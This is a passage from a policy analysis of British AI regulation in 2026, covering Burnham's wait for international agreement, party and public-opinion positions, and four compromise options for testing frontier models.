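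When MPs asked Burnham on 30 November about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said the cyber bill gave ministers a way to add requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has set no timetable for a separate law.

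His approach has some advantages. Developers would prefer one set of rules to 20, and a British law that differed from the Manchester Compact might need changing within a year. Such a law might also annoy the United States just before Burnham needed its support.

Ritchie argues the reverse, that a country that has acted alone shows it is serious, brings evidence of what works and has more to offer in a negotiation. Britain could, for instance, agree to recognise American test results if the United States shared them promptly. That would be a concession only if British law otherwise required a separate test.

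Waiting until after the Manchester summit in November 2027 could also delay a law until 2029. If ministers then held a 12-week consultation, put a bill in the King's Speech in May 2028 and took nine months to pass it, it would become law in February 2029. Companies would still need time to prepare, and the next general election is due by August 2029. Consulting on a bill during 2027 would save about a year without committing Britain to a final text before the summit.

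### Who wants a law?

Labour is divided. Reynolds opposes compulsory testing and Burnham wants to wait, while Byrne, Sobel and many backbenchers want legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a comprehensive AI law, but the government emphasised the existing regulators in its reply of 20 November. The journalist Shehab Khan said of Burnham's guardrails that "principles are not laws" and recalled the promise in Labour's manifesto (Khan).

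The other parties hold a range of views on regulating AI. The Conservatives chose voluntary testing in government, but two of their peers, Lord Holmes and Lord Goldsmith, are among the best-known campaigners for stronger rules. Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake wants binding rules on the most powerful systems. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in 2024 the Liberal Democrats hoped to join the United States and the EU in setting common standards for testing and auditing AI, while the Greens favoured a precautionary approach. Danny Kruger of Reform UK said that the restrictions on Anthropic's models showed Britain was "irrelevant to the big decisions about AI", a complaint that could equally support a British law or more spending on British models.

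Among the research and campaign groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Smith and others think Britain depends too heavily on foreign models to risk discouraging their developers.

Some of the pressure comes from people whom ministers can't easily dismiss as opponents of technology. In her speech in Doha, the head of MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm, though she could have meant a voluntary one. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme as Reynolds that companies should pause AI training.

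### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that a law would be popular. Ritchie cites three, without giving their sample sizes or exact questions:

- In early 2025, 78% of the British public thought the government should regulate AI.
- In December 2025, 89% wanted a new independent AI regulator.
- In 2026, 85% thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure.

Support was high in each poll, but the questions seem to have differed, so the figures do not show whether it rose or fell. In the latest poll Ritchie cites, supporters of every party wanted stronger laws, as did 79% of the "market optimists", the 16% of respondents who were most hopeful about AI. If the poll sampled 2,000 people, a common size for a national poll, that group would have had about 320 members and a margin of error of four to five percentage points, far too small to put the majority in doubt.

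However, it is easy to agree that AI should be safe, and the questions, as Ritchie reports them, did not ask people to choose between a testing law and getting new models sooner, which is the choice Reynolds says they would face. Someone who wants "stronger laws" may also be thinking of fake images or job losses. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October, found that people were concerned mainly about privacy and trust, which a law on frontier models would do little to address, and that half of the public still used AI every week.

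YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was already rising in September, when staff at the AI companies began to speak out. Some of this worry could fade as news coverage shifts to other topics. But Ritchie writes that in every region more people are concerned about AI than excited by it, with a gap of 27 percentage points in London and 67 in the East of England.

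The issue may also affect elections. According to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 national survey, Labour has lost between 13 and 24 percentage points in every region since the 2024 election, and the voters who left are markedly more concerned about AI than those who stayed. Voters who left tend to move to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform if they do not. This does not prove that AI drove anyone away from Labour, since people unhappy with the government may be more worried about many things, including AI.

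### Four compromises

Ministers could do more than they do now without creating a regulator with powers to block models.

| Option | Whom it would bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow testing law | Large developers that sell in Britain | The US government might object |
| Reserve power | Nobody until ministers used it | Ministers might never use it |
| Conditions on public contracts | Developers whose models public bodies buy | Developers could give up the contracts |
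| Law triggered by an international agreement | Nobody until enough countries agreed | Other countries would decide when it began |

A narrow testing law would do only what Kyle promised in 2024 and Starmer's officials later worked on. A developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to tell the government about a new model and let the Institute test it for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before selling it in Britain. The Institute could not block the sale, so companies would have less reason to hide problems from it. The law would need an exception for a company whose own government had forbidden it to share the model.

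Reynolds would have less reason to object to a reserve power. Parliament would pass the same duties, but they would not apply while developers cooperated. If a company refused a reasonable request, ministers could impose the duties on it for a limited time, with the approval of both Houses. A company that already worked with the Institute would pay almost nothing extra, so by the formula above it would have almost no reason to leave.

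Ministers might never use the power, since if they fear losing access now, they would probably fear it just as much later. Parliament could reduce that risk by requiring the Institute to report each year which companies had refused it access, and ministers to explain within a month why they had not acted.

Conditions on public contracts would be the quickest to introduce, because the government can set many of its own terms as a customer without a new Act. It could refuse to buy AI services unless the Institute had been able to test the model behind them. It should require access to the model rather than a passing result, because the Institute does not certify any system as safe. A small company that sells appointment software to a hospital could not persuade OpenAI to accept a test, so the government would have to deal with developers itself and publish a list of the models it had been able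 to examine. The public could also use the list to see which developers had refused.

This would work best on companies that want the state as a customer, as Anthropic did when it signed its agreement with Kyle in 2025. This approach would have no effect on a developer that sold only to private businesses or gave its models away. The new power Martin describes, to make essential services stop using a supplier, would extend the government's influence to energy, water, transport and health companies. But that power is meant for threats to national security, and using it only because a developer had refused a test might be hard to defend in court.

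A law triggered by international agreement is closest to Burnham's plan. Parliament would pass it now, and it would take effect once a certain number of G20 countries had adopted similar rules. Companies would have time to prepare, and Burnham could show other leaders a finished text. But the G20's agreements are seldom legally binding, so the law would have to define what counted as a similar rule. If the law required the United States to adopt such rules first, the White House could prevent it from ever taking effect.

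A final date would remove that veto. The law could take effect on 1 January 2029 even without an agreement, unless Parliament voted to postpone it. Other countries would have two years to influence the British rules, and ministers who wanted to delay them further would have to persuade MPs.
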